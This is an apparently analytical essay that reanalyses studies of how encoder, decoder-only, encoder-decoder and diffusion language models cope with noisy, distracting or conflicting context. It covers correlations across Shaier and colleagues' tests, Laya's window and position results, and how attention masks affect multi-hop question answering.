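### A pattern on one dataset

On SciQ, models that did worse under noise tended to do better under conflict. DistilBERT collapsed under noise but came third under conflict, within about two points of the best model. Longformer resisted noise best but came second to last under conflict. In 11 of the 15 pairs of models, the one with the lower noise score has the higher conflict score. On MedMCQA, this is true of only 4 pairs, 3 of which include DistilBERT. Besides DistilBERT, Shaier and colleagues give three pairs as examples of the trend: ALBERT and RoBERTa, Longformer and RoBERTa, and BERT and BigBird. On the known questions, all three pairs fit the trend on SciQ but go against it on MedMCQA.

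Shaier and colleagues also measured consistency, a third score, which is how often a model gave the same answer with a random passage as it did without a passage. They paired each question with five passages taken at random from other questions. Every model got the same kind of random passage, with no search for harmful words, so consistency is a fairer comparison of how easily irrelevant text changes a model's answers.

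The paper reports no correlations. The ones below come from ranking the six models by the scores in its table. A correlation of 1 means that two scores put the models in the same order, and −1 means that they put them in opposite orders.

| Questions | Noise and conflict | Noise and consistency | Conflict and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, known | −0.71 | +0.94 | −0.77 |
| SciQ, unknown | −0.71 | +0.66 | −0.89 |
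| MedMCQA, known | +0.54 | +0.60 | +0.89 |
| MedMCQA, unknown | +0.09 | −0.31 | +0.71 |

The SciQ rows are what we would expect if models differed mainly in how much any text in the context affects their answers. The more easily affected models would be hurt more by both gibberish and random passages, and would be more likely to adopt a replaced answer. This is the paper's best evidence for the "attentive to everything" explanation, although the authors don't use the consistency scores to argue for it.

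On the known MedMCQA questions, by contrast, all three correlations are positive, as they would be if some models were better than others at the whole task. ALBERT had the lowest score with the original context, with noise and with a replaced answer, and was also the least consistent. Differences in accuracy with the original context don't fully explain the correlations. If we divide each model's scores by that accuracy, the correlation between noise and conflict is still +0.49 on MedMCQA and −0.77 on SciQ.

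With only six models, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.71 would turn up about one time in seven even if the two rankings were unrelated. The two SciQ rows are also not independent, because the same fine-tuned models produced both. If distractible models were generally better at following a changed context, we would expect at least a hint of this on MedMCQA, but the known questions there show the opposite trend.

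On MedMCQA, however, the division into known and unknown questions shows little about what the models had learned. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and the models scored between 22.7% and 32.3% without context. If a model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know the answer, about nine in ten of BigBird's "known" questions on MedMCQA would be lucky guesses, compared with about a quarter on SciQ, where it scored 56.4% without context. Shaier and colleagues mention this problem in their limitations.

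Some of the other MedMCQA scores are hard to explain. Shaier and colleagues also tested each model with both a replaced answer and added noise. BERT scored 56.5% on known questions with the replaced answer alone and 73.5% when the context also contained harmful noise. RoBERTa's score rose from 62.1% to 73.0%. Words that a program chose because they hurt the model should not raise BERT's accuracy by 17 points, and the paper does not explain why they did. The MedMCQA results are a reason to doubt that the SciQ pattern is general, but these scores are too odd to support the opposite pattern.

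The paper also contradicts itself about consistency. The abstract and the discussion of the results state that models less susceptible to noise are not necessarily more consistent when the context is irrelevant, but the introduction states that they are. In the table above, the introduction's claim holds for three of the four groups of questions, but not for the unknown MedMCQA questions. The correlation of +0.94 on known SciQ questions is the strongest of the twelve, so the abstract understates a relationship that is at least as clear as the one between noise and conflict.

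### How much of the conflict score is about conflict

A replaced answer should cause more trouble when the model remembers the original one, and on SciQ it does. All six models scored between 3 and 7 points lower on known questions than on unknown ones. But scores on unknown questions also fell a long way. BigBird dropped from 99.1% to 75.2% on known questions and from 96.6% to 78.6% on unknown ones. For every model, the drop on unknown questions was between 72% and 81% of the drop on known questions. (The paper's text gives RoBERTa a drop of 33.2 points on known questions, which is Longformer's figure in the table. RoBERTa's was 26.1.)

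Remembering the correct answer therefore doesn't explain most of the loss. A model can still favour a wrong option from memory on a question whose answer it doesn't know, which would explain part of it. Some of the rest probably comes from replacements that don't fit the sentence and from synonyms of the original answer. Earlier work cited by Shaier and colleagues found that swapping names in a passage can damage its grammar. If that happened here, the conflict score partly measures how well a model handles odd sentences.

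DistilBERT had an advantage because it also generated the replacement words. It had already assigned them a high probability in that position, and the tested version started from the same pretraining. This may be why it came first under conflict on the known MedMCQA questions and third on SciQ. Excluding DistilBERT widens the difference between the datasets, with the correlation between noise and conflict on known questions becoming −0.80 on SciQ and +0.90 on MedMCQA.

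Reliance on memory is unlikely to be the main cause of the SciQ pattern. A model that relies heavily on memory would resist noise on questions it knows and be slow to accept a replaced answer, even if it spread its attention over the context in the same way as other models. But if memory were the main cause, the pattern should weaken or disappear on unknown questions, where memory gives the wrong answer, and the correlation there is also −0.71. This supports an explanation that has to do with the context.

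### Whether attention could explain the differences

Shaier and colleagues did not measure attention, so the explanation is a guess based only on the models' answers. "More attentive to everything in the context" could mean that a model gives the context a larger share of its attention or that it spreads its attention more evenly across the context. A larger share would help with a replaced answer, but a more even spread might not, because the replaced answer is only a small part of its passage.

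The experiment also cannot show how long-context models differ from encoders. All six models, including Longformer and BigBird, are encoders, and none is decoder-only.

The restricted attention of Longformer and BigBird probably mattered little in this test. The paper gives no text lengths, but models like BERT usually accept at most 512 tokens, so longer inputs would have had to be cut for them. If Longformer and BigBird read the same inputs, they had close to full attention. In a text of up to 257 tokens, every token in Longformer can attend to every other one. At 512 tokens, each can attend to about three quarters of the text on average, even without global tokens. BigBird's eight blocks of 64 tokens add up to 512, so each token can attend to all or nearly all of a text that long. The weakness on distant text that Qin and colleagues found would also have had little effect on inputs this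 short.

The scores of three related models make it even harder to attribute the differences in performance to attention patterns. Longformer and BigBird both started from RoBERTa's trained weights and were trained further on longer documents, so all three models should attend about equally broadly on short texts. On known SciQ questions under noise, Longformer scored 71.4%, BigBird 36.7% and RoBERTa 20.0%. On MedMCQA the order was reversed, with RoBERTa at 76.6%, BigBird at 65.5% and Longformer at 61.7%. A stable difference in how broadly the models attend would not reverse between school science and medicine. Chance differences in fine-tuning, or in how well the search for harmful words worked, could produce such a reversal.

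The models' ranking changes again with more natural distractors. In HotpotQA, each question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, eight of which don't help. Zaheer and colleagues report answer F1 scores of 75.7 for BigBird, 74.3 for Longformer and 73.5 for RoBERTa, which had to read the paragraphs in pieces. No model was tested without the eight extra paragraphs, so these results don't show how much the distractors lowered each model's score. BigBird was also pretrained with far more computing power than Longformer.

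The noise scores also count against the other rival claim, that only the share of attention left on the evidence matters. A model's known questions are, by definition, those it answers correctly with no context, so if the gibberish only drew attention away from the passage, the model could still answer from memory. With random passages, which give it no evidence to attend to, DistilBERT still answered 67.9% of its known SciQ questions correctly. With the right passage and the gibberish, it answered 4.0% correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. RoBERTa's 20.0% is also below chance. The added words must have pushed these models towards particular wrong options.

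So the effect of distracting tokens depends on their value vectors as well as their attention weights. A token with a modest weight can change the answer if its value vector points strongly towards a wrong option. This limits the claim about the evidence share, but perhaps only narrowly, because the search selected words for this effect. An ordinary irrelevant paragraph may cause errors mainly by taking weight away from the evidence.

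The conflict test provides little evidence about that claim. The altered passage is as long as the original, the new answer is in the same place, and no distractor or rival statement in the context draws attention away from it. Testing whether distractible models are better at handling contradictions *within* a context would require keeping the original answer in the text and adding the new one beside it.

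The combined test is closer to a realistic context because it includes both a replaced answer to follow and noise to ignore. On known SciQ questions, Longformer scored 31.2%, BERT 29.8%, ALBERT 20.0%, RoBERTa 17.0%, BigBird 11.0% and DistilBERT 1.0%. This is almost the same order as for noise alone. The three models that did best with a replaced answer did worst here, so their tendency to adopt that answer did not help once the context also contained noise. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 96%, comes from DistilBERT's fall from 97.4% to 1.0%. That figure is in percentage points; DistilBERT lost 99% of its original accuracy.

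### Models that write their answers

Shaier and colleagues also tested models that write an answer instead of choosing one. Two of these, T5 and BART, are encoder-decoder models. Without context, they answered less than 1% of the SQuAD questions correctly, so only the unknown questions give usable scores:

| Model | Original | Noise | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 72.6 | 68.9 | 63.5 |
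| T5-base | 78.4 | 75.4 | 64.7 |
| BART | 65.4 | 59.9 | 50.2 |

Noise lowered these models' scores by only 3 to 6 points. They may be more robust than the six encoders, but Shaier and colleagues point out that the search may also have been weaker, because it looked for words that made the correct answer as a whole harder for the model to predict, rather than words that lowered the probability of a correct option. On AdversarialQA, whose questions were written to defeat earlier models, T5-base improved with the noise, from 27.2% to 37.7%, which would not happen if the search had found truly harmful words.

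T5-base ranks first and BART last in all three columns. Since the order is the same with the original context as with noise and conflict, it probably reflects general skill at the task. Taken alone, the noise and conflict scores show the opposite of the SciQ pattern, because the model that copes best with noise also copes best with a replaced answer. However, three models, two of them versions of T5, are too few to test the trend.

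Shaier and colleagues could not run the noise test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because its search needs access to the model. They graded the other tests by exact match, and with the original SQuAD passage GPT-3.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-4 scored 13.4%. Those scores can't be a fair measure of how well the models read a paragraph. Two annotators judged that 28% of a sample of 100 GPT-3.5 responses answered the question, many more than exact match had accepted.

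Exact match also determined which questions counted as known. Without context, GPT-4 gave an exact match for 8.7% of the SQuAD questions, although annotators judged that 69 of a sample of 100 could be answered without the passage. On the known questions, its score fell from 45.3% with the original passage to 12.1% with a replaced answer. GPT-4 may have ignored the changed passage, or it may have followed it but worded the answer differently. For example, if Vienna had replaced Prague in the passage, "Tesla moved to Vienna in 1880" would be a correct response, but exact match would mark it wrong.

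## A modern encoder given a longer window

The six encoders that Shaier and colleagues compared differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reach. A better test changes only how much text a single model reads. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026) does this with Laya, a small public model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya reads 512 tokens by default, but users can raise this limit, called the window, without retraining.

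Laya uses ModernBERT, an encoder-only model that Warner, Chaffin and colleagues presented as a successor to BERT in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024). They trained it on 1.7 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024, then on another 300 billion in sequences of 8,192. In every third layer, each token can attend to the whole input, which ordinary tokens in Longformer and BigBird can't do on long texts. In the other layers, each token can attend only to a neighbourhood of 128 tokens. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of smaller versions of Laya, reports that ten of Laya's 28 layers attend to the whole input, including the first and the last. With a large enough window, Laya can therefore compare any two parts of a text directly.

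### How Laya packs its input

Laya puts the question first, then the options, each with a mask token before it, and then the text. The encoder processes the whole sequence once, and a small two-layer network turns the vectors at the mask tokens into one score per option. Laya then converts the scores into probabilities.

The question and options use up part of the window:

room for the text = window − tokens in the question and options − 1

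A sentiment question with three options takes 26 tokens, which leaves 485 for the text, or about 350 to 400 English words. Long option descriptions can reduce that to 319 tokens. If the text is too long, Laya cuts off the end and returns its probabilities as usual. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an independent audit, found that the multilingual version does the same beyond 1,024 tokens.

### Documents with the evidence in a known place

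Khan and T built long documents around 177 short texts so that they would know exactly where the evidence was. They used 36 texts each for sentiment, hardware faults, urgency and topic, and 33 about the responsible department or the risk of losing a customer. One of the sentiment texts is "Wow. Just wow. Incredible service." In the main test, they placed each text between 0 and 1,500 tokens into an 1,800-token document and filled the rest with office notices, such as ones about room bookings and badges.

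A second test used four kinds of added text:

- office notices
- encyclopedic statements
- texts from the other tasks
- for sentiment questions only, other texts with a neutral sentiment

The first two are neutral filler. The neutral-sentiment texts are rival statements, because each supports the answer "neutral". Texts from other tasks are harder to classify, since an urgent complaint may also express a sentiment.

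The documents are artificial. A language model wrote and labelled the short texts, and the office notices come from a pool of only 62 sentences in shuffled order. A different language model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels. Khan and T expect their findings about where the window ends to carry over to real documents, but not their figures for how much a text distracts the model. Because each task has about 36 texts, they also advise against interpreting ten-point differences between tasks.

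They tested the released model and two versions that they trained further. The short-text version learned from 2,818 examples, most of them only a sentence or two long. The long-text version learned from the same examples and 761 longer copies, in which 100 to 900 words of office text surrounded the original. These are the percentage scores by the number of tokens in front of the evidence:

| Version and window | 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
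|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, 512 | 59 | 33 | 36 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Released, 2,048 | 60 | 38 | 40 | 36 | 36 | 33 | 33 |
| Short-text, 2,048 | 82 | 34 | 38 | 34 | 36 | 30 | 29 |
| Long-text, 512 | 77 | 67 | 75 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Long-text, 2,048 | 84 | 74 | 76 | 69 | 71 | 53 | 53 |

### Text cut off and text read but not used

When the evidence lay entirely beyond the window, the released model scored 26.4%, about the same as random guessing (27.0%) and below the 35.6% from always choosing each question's most common answer. Without evidence, the model usually chose the same option, which was often not the most common answer. On sentiment questions, it gave the same answer for 90.7% of documents without evidence.

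The released model also lost accuracy on text inside its window. The whole document fits in a 2,048-token window, but the model's score fell from 60% when the evidence came first to 38% when 100 tokens of office notices came before it. Across all positions and windows, the model scored 38.5% when the evidence was fully visible, only 12 points more than when the evidence was missing.

Text before the evidence was much more harmful to accuracy than text after it. When Khan and T placed the evidence 100 tokens from the start and lengthened the document from 400 to 2,000 tokens, the released model's accuracy rose from 29% to 38%. With the evidence at the end, accuracy fell from 50% to 39%, although the longest documents slightly exceeded the window for some questions.

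This result doesn't fit easily with the claim that only the share of attention left on the evidence matters. Filler takes attention weight wherever it is placed, so 1,600 extra tokens after the evidence should have caused some loss. The claim could still hold if those tokens received almost no weight, or if text before the evidence lowers the evidence's weight by moving it further from the question. But a gradual effect of distance doesn't fit well either, because the first 100 tokens caused nearly all of the loss and the next 700 very little.

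Khan and T suggest that the model judges the document as a whole, so a document made up mostly of office notices seems unremarkable. They didn't test this, and it doesn't explain why the model does much better when the evidence comes first in a document with just as many notices.

Users can't recognise either problem from the model's confidence. The released model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.57 both when the evidence was visible and when it was missing. Laya sets a flag when it drops text, but the flag only indicates that the text was too long. In two thirds of the flagged cases in this test, all the evidence was still inside the window.

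### What a longer window adds and what training adds

Increasing the window from 512 to 2,048 tokens raised the released model's accuracy by 6.2 points, averaged over all positions of the evidence. The short-text version gained 3.4 points and the long-text version 21.6, so a longer window did not by itself make Laya use the additional tokens.

Training on long documents had a larger effect. When the evidence was visible, the long-text version scored 27.6 points higher than the short-text version (68.4% against 40.8%, with a 95% interval for the difference of 22.3 to 33.1 points). Khan and T compared the two versions at the same window sizes, and both have the same architecture, so the amount of text each could see can't explain the difference. When the evidence was missing, the long-text version scored 0.1 points higher.

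The long-text version had learned from office text, however, and the main test used the same kind of filler, though with different sentences. The second test shows how far the gain extends to other text. Nothing was cut off here, and the scores are percentages with 800 tokens of added text:

| Added text | Released | Short-text | Long-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 95 | 94 |
| Office notices | 52 | 55 | 76 |
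| Encyclopedic statements | 57 | 62 | 80 |
| Texts from other tasks | 42 | 44 | 44 |

(The number of requests implies that this test used only 141 of the 177 texts, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

Averaged over 100, 300 and 800 tokens of added text, training on long documents improved results by 19.2 points when the added text was office notices and by 13.2 when it was encyclopedic statements, which the training examples did not contain. When the added text came from other tasks, results fell by 2.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The model seems to have learned to ignore neutral text, but not to pick out the evidence among similar texts. The test may be partly responsible for this failure, because if a document contains two complaints and the question asks about its sentiment, nothing in the input identifies which complaint to judge.

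The size of the gain is uncertain for other reasons too. Khan and T trained each version only once. The long-text version saw 27% more examples, and they did not train a comparison version on the same number of extra short examples. The gain also shrank beyond the 1,024-token training window, with accuracy falling from 71% at 800 tokens to 53% at 1,000.

Work on document retrieval supports the view that a model's training matters more than how far its attention reaches. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models to find documents that answer a query, varying only where the answer appeared in the training documents. When the answer was near the end of a test document, ModernBERT-large scored 0.447 out of 1 for ranking quality after training on documents with early answers, and 0.743 after training on documents with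 late ones. After training on early answers, its score for the worst answer position was 43% below its score for the best. Training on a balanced mix of positions reduced this gap to 12%.

This could explain why Laya's short-text version fell from 82% to 34% when 100 tokens were placed before the evidence. Its training texts usually contained only the evidence, so the evidence began at the first token. But the same version scored 70% when the evidence came last in a 400-token document, which a simple preference for the beginning would not predict.

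Warner and colleagues saw a similar effect of training in long-document search, where fine-tuning ModernBERT-large on long documents from the same dataset raised its score from 34.3 to 48.6. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) hid a medical fact in French documents and tested whether ModernBERT-type encoders could detect it. With standard training, accuracy fell from 57% at 512 tokens to 43% at 8,192. Temporarily training the encoder to predict the next word raised its overall accuracy from 51.6% to 62.2%. The results from this French test are weaker evidence because it had only two possible answers and many scores are close to what guessing might achieve.

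### Two pieces of evidence with different answers

Khan and T also put two texts with different labels into the same document, which creates a conflict within the context. The table gives the percentage of the released model's answers that followed the first and the second text, with a 2,048-token window and 80 pairs per question:

| Question | Adjacent | 100 tokens apart | 400 tokens apart | 900 tokens apart |
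|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 32 / 68 | 44 / 46 | 48 / 52 | 71 / 28 |
| Hardware fault | 21 / 44 | 18 / 41 | 18 / 30 | 20 / 31 |

On sentiment, the model's answers matched the second text more often when the two texts were adjacent. Neither text had a clear advantage when they were 100 or 400 tokens apart, and at 900 tokens more answers matched the first. With a 512-token window, which cut off the second text at that distance, 84% of answers matched the first text and 9% matched the second. On hardware faults, when the model could read both texts, its answers matched the second more often than the first at every distance, but many matched neither.

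The long-text version was much better at using evidence after filler, but it was also more one-sided. With two sentiment texts 400 tokens apart, its output matched the first in 12% of cases and the second in 75%. This test has no correct answer, so it measures which text has more influence on the output and can't support the claim that broader attention helps models handle contradictions.

The neutral-sentiment texts come closer to such a test, because Khan and T did count one answer as correct. All three models scored 100% without these texts. With 800 tokens of them, the released model scored 88%, the long-text version 73% and the short-text version 53%. But judging by the sample sizes, there were only 25 questions. The correct answer was also always positive or negative, so a model that rarely answers "neutral" would look robust even if it couldn't tell the evidence from the neutral texts.

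### Scanning short windows

Khan and T also tried reading a long document in pieces. The scan uses windows of 312 tokens, each starting 156 tokens after the previous one. Laya answers the question for every window, and the scan keeps the answer with the highest probability. These are the percentage scores on 1,120 documents of 1,000 or 1,800 tokens, built from 80 of the short texts:

| Method | Released | Short-text |
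|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens | 28 | 33 |
| One window of 2,048 tokens | 33 | 39 |
| Scan | 40 | 46 |

The scan beat the long window by 7.8 points with the released model and 7.0 with the short-text version, even though no token could attend to anything more than 311 tokens away. It also worked about equally well wherever the evidence was. Khan and T attribute the gain to each window having less distracting text. The scan can't be very good at finding the right window, because it relies on the model's confidence, which doesn't indicate whether the evidence is in the model's input.

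The scan needs 6 passes through the model for a 1,000-token document and 11 for an 1,800-token one. It took 226 milliseconds on the longer document, compared with 117 for a single long window. Khan and T did not run the scan with the long-text version, so we don't know whether scanning still helps a model that can use a long window.

They did not measure attention either, so their results can't show whether Laya gave the evidence too little weight or gave it enough and failed to use it. Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *LMK > CLS*, measured attention in mmBERT-base, the multilingual counterpart of ModernBERT. In the last layer, the token at the start of the input, whose vector represents the whole document, gave most of its attention to early tokens. Training on longer texts reduced this concentration without removing it, and it increased on texts longer than those in training.

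Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, found a similar pattern in mGTE, another encoder that reads up to 8,192 tokens, although the pattern only partly matched which passages dominated the document's vector. Forcing the first token to divide its attention evenly among blocks of the text gave later passages more influence on that vector, with no change in the encoder's reach. Laya's mask tokens may behave differently, since they come after the question and are used to choose between options instead of summarising a document.

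## Models that read in one direction and models that read in both

Laya and the six older encoders all read in both directions, whereas a decoder-only model represents each passage using only the text before it. Comparing all the passages while reading them might help a model tell the evidence from the distractors, but it would also give the distractors more ways to influence how the model represents the evidence.

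### Position effects in an early comparison

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were the passages a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer, so most were hard distractors. Liu and colleagues varied where the passage with the answer appeared in the list.

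The chat models of the time usually did best with the evidence at the beginning or end and worst with it in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the evidence and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the evidence in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

To see whether the causal mask was responsible, Liu and colleagues tested two encoder-decoder models, Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5-XXL, whose encoders read the passages in both directions. When the input had 10 passages, it fit within the 2,048-token length of Flan-UL2's training inputs, and the model's position gap was only 1.9 points. Inputs with 20 or 30 passages exceeded that length, and Flan-UL2, like the decoder-only models, did worse when the evidence was in the middle. The decoder-only models' scores varied with position even when the input was well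 within their own limits. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bidirectional encoder can better estimate how important each passage is because it can take later passages into account.

Their evidence for this is thin. They present Flan-T5-XXL as a second model that is steady within its training length, but that length was 512 tokens, and ten passages of about 100 tokens each would exceed it. In another test, the decoder-only MPT-30B-Instruct had a position gap of about 4 points, only about 2 more than Flan-UL2. A small gap also doesn't show that a model resists distractors, since the model could lose the same amount of accuracy at every position. Ruling this out would require scores with the evidence passage alone, and the paper's table of those scores leaves out both encoder-decoders.

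### Why it can help to repeat the question

In these tests, the question came after the passages, so a decoder-only model represented every passage without information about the question. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the passages, which let every passage token attend to it.

This worked very well on an artificial task in which models received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given key. With 300 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) scored 45.6% at the worst position when the key appeared only at the end, and 100% when it appeared at both ends. The mask may explain the improvement, because the tokens of each pair can attend to the key if it comes first. The representation of the matching pair can then already contain the information that it matches, which leaves the model less to work out when it starts its answer.

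With Wikipedia passages, repeating the question changed little. Accuracy rose slightly when the evidence came first and fell slightly when it came later. This is probably because only one key matches exactly, whereas the search system picked all the passages for their similarity to the question. Attending to the question isn't enough to tell which passage contains the answer.

The question should also stay at the end. Lee and colleagues found that when random chat history followed the question, models tended to respond to the last message in that history instead of the question.

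### Evidence in an unhelpful order

Reading direction should matter more when the answer depends on several passages. Take the question "Which river flows through the city that Tesla moved to in 1880?" One document reports that he moved to Prague, and another that the Vltava flows through Prague. If the river document comes first, a decoder-only model represents it before anything in the context has linked Prague to Tesla.

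Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of document order without any distractors. They used MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions need two to four documents, and gave four decoder-only models just those documents in every possible order. F1 scores in the best and worst orders differed by at least 10 points, and by up to 26 on the questions with more steps. These figures overstate the effect, because the researchers picked the best and worst order for each question afterwards, based on the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Four documents have 24 possible orders and two documents have only 2, so chance alone would make the difference larger for questions that need more documents.

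One remedy is to repeat the whole context. If documents A and B appear as A, B, A, B, then B also comes before A, and the model can use the first copy of each document when it reads the second copy of the other. With distractors included, this raised F1 by up to 30 points, but it made the input much longer.

Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, changed the mask instead. They also used MuSiQue, but kept its distractors, which bring the context to as many as 20 documents. They fine-tuned eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on 19,938 questions, once with the normal causal mask and once with a prefix mask. In a context of *c* tokens, the prefix mask lets token *i* attend to token *j* if

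j ≤ i, or both i ≤ c and j ≤ c

This widens only the reach of the context tokens, since the answer tokens could already attend to the whole context under the causal mask.

Huang and colleagues tested each version with the documents in their original order, in the order of the reasoning steps (forward) and in the reverse order (backward). The table gives percentage accuracy in the original order on 2,417 questions. The order gap is forward accuracy minus backward accuracy, in percentage points.

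| Model | Not fine-tuned | Causal | Bidirectional | Order gap, causal | Order gap, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.9 | 27.1 | 30.3 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.4 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.8 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.6 | 58.1 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.2 | 33.1 | 40.9 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
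| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.7 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4 | 63.5 | 65.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The prefix mask raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average and reduced the average order gap from 4.3 to 1.6 points. Fine-tuning with the causal mask had already added 26 points. Huang and colleagues report one training run per version, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, but all eight models improved. Accuracy also improved on 2WikiMultihopQA, which they didn't use for fine-tuning. On its two-step "inference" questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 33.3% with the causal mask and 41.0% with the prefix mask, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.4% and 56.1%.

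Without fine-tuning, the decoder-only models showed no consistent preference for either order. This is surprising if the causal mask makes order matter, since they all had one. Perhaps they weren't combining the documents as they read them, so a bad order didn't hurt them. A related test in *CAFE* (2025) supports this explanation, as it found no sign that a language model combined two evidence documents before it reached the question. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to combine documents as they read. The documents in the training data were in random order, so the preference for forward order can't have come from how they were arranged.

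Models that read in both directions can also be sensitive to order. Four of the five Flan-T5 models had order gaps between 3.6 and 4.6 points, about the same as the causal models after fine-tuning. Two other encoder-decoders, T0 and T0pp, showed no order preference, and Huang and colleagues conclude that Flan-T5's preference comes from its training data.

### Combining evidence or ignoring distractors

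Accuracy was higher with the prefix mask, perhaps because the models became better at combining the evidence documents or better at ignoring the distractors. Huang and colleagues didn't test the models without them, so we don't know how much the distractors lowered either version's accuracy.

In another test, they removed the document needed for the first step and looked separately at questions where Qwen2.5 7B didn't know that step from memory. With both documents present, the bidirectional version scored 70.9% on two-step questions and the causal version 63.9%. With the first document removed, the scores were 37.7% and 36.2%. The advantage shrank from 7.0 points to 1.5, although the model still had to find the remaining evidence among the distractors. This suggests that the bidirectional mask mainly helped the model connect the two documents. However, many of these questions may be impossible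 to answer without the first document, which would make any benefit from better filtering harder to detect.

The results for longer questions are less clear. On four-step questions, the advantage fell from 8.7 to 4.5 points, and on three-step questions it was small to begin with. The causal version's accuracy on four-step questions rose slightly when the first document was missing, from 56.2% to 57.2%. The models evidently answered many of these questions without following every step, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined all the evidence.

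The prefix mask let context tokens attend to later context tokens as well as earlier ones, and it improved accuracy in a context full of distractors. This is evidence against the idea that letting tokens attend to more of the context always makes a model easier to distract. It doesn't show that the model ignored the distractors or how evenly it spread its attention. The experiment also contained no deliberate contradictions.

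### What the attention score measures

Huang and colleagues also measured how much attention each document received. For a document *d* and a given layer, their information contribution score is

IC(d) = average over heads and answer tokens a of Σ α(a, t), summed over the tokens t in d

For an evidence document, this is the attention from the answer tokens to the evidence, averaged over all heads. When Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly, the document for the last step, which contains the answer, received the most attention. Attention was more even when the model answered wrongly, and in those cases, without fine-tuning, the strongest distractor received almost as much as the evidence.

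This fits the claim that the share of attention left on the evidence matters, but the correct and incorrect answers came from different questions. A second test avoids this problem. The researchers shuffled each question's documents 20 times and kept the answer from the order in which a single document received the most attention. Accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. The method doesn't require knowing which document is the evidence, so it could work in practice.

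The test still doesn't show that more attention causes better answers. The highest-scoring order usually had the last-step document near the end of the context, and position could affect both attention and accuracy. Huang and colleagues also don't say whether the prefix mask increased attention on the evidence, so we can't tell whether it worked that way.

*CAFE* comes closer to a causal test by blocking attention directly. The score fell from 60.5 to 48.0 when the question could not attend to the first evidence document, and to 59.5 when it could not attend to two irrelevant documents. If the irrelevant documents did harm by taking attention away from the evidence, blocking them should have raised the score. Two documents may have been too few to show this effect, and the answer tokens may still have been able to attend to them.

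### Bidirectional models that generate text

Diffusion language models offer another way to test reading direction. They start with mask tokens in place of the answer and gradually replace them with words, and every token can attend to every other. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with the decoder-only Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt contained 10 examples of the task, such as picking the adjective from three words, and 40 examples of an irrelevant task, such as picking the largest number. The model had to infer the rule from the 10 relevant examples, which the researchers placed together at different points in the prompt.

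Both diffusion models did best when the relevant examples were next to the test question, and their accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. When Piskorz and colleagues moved the question, the best position for the examples moved with it. Adding mask tokens, which carry no information, after the question also lowered LLaDA's accuracy, despite its bidirectional attention.

The diffusion models showed no strong advantage for text at the start of the context. Researchers often attribute this advantage to the causal mask, which makes the first tokens the only ones that every other token can use. The mask can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage also appears in Flan-UL2 on long inputs and in the encoder-only Laya, both of which read the input in both directions. Khan and T report that Laya scored 62% with the evidence before 800 tokens of office notices, 42% with it in the middle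 and 51% with it at the end.

Whether a model appears sensitive to position also depends on how hard the task is. In *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026), Dream-7B found the answer at every position in contexts of up to 4,000 tokens and became sensitive to position only at 8,000. Piskorz and colleagues found strong position effects in the same model within its training length of 2,048 tokens, because their task was harder. Flan-UL2's small position gap might also have been larger on a harder task.

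### What a fair comparison would need

Most comparisons of reading direction use models that were also trained differently. In Huang and colleagues' study, Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 47.3%, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5 scored 19.8% without fine-tuning. But Flan-T5's training had already included a collection of more than 1,800 tasks, and after fine-tuning on MuSiQue, the Qwen model scored 50.2% with its causal mask.

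Converting a model from one type to the other doesn't solve the problem. In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) turned decoder-only Gemma 3 models into encoder-decoders. The largest model's score on RULER, a set of long-context tests, rose from 66.8 to 81.7 at 32,000 tokens and from 51.7 to 57.6 at 128,000. They credit the architecture, but the converted model had roughly twice as many parameters, excluding word embeddings, and had trained on about 2 trillion more tokens. They also claim consistently better long-context results, but after instruction tuning, the converted model scored 39.5 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 46.9 for the original.

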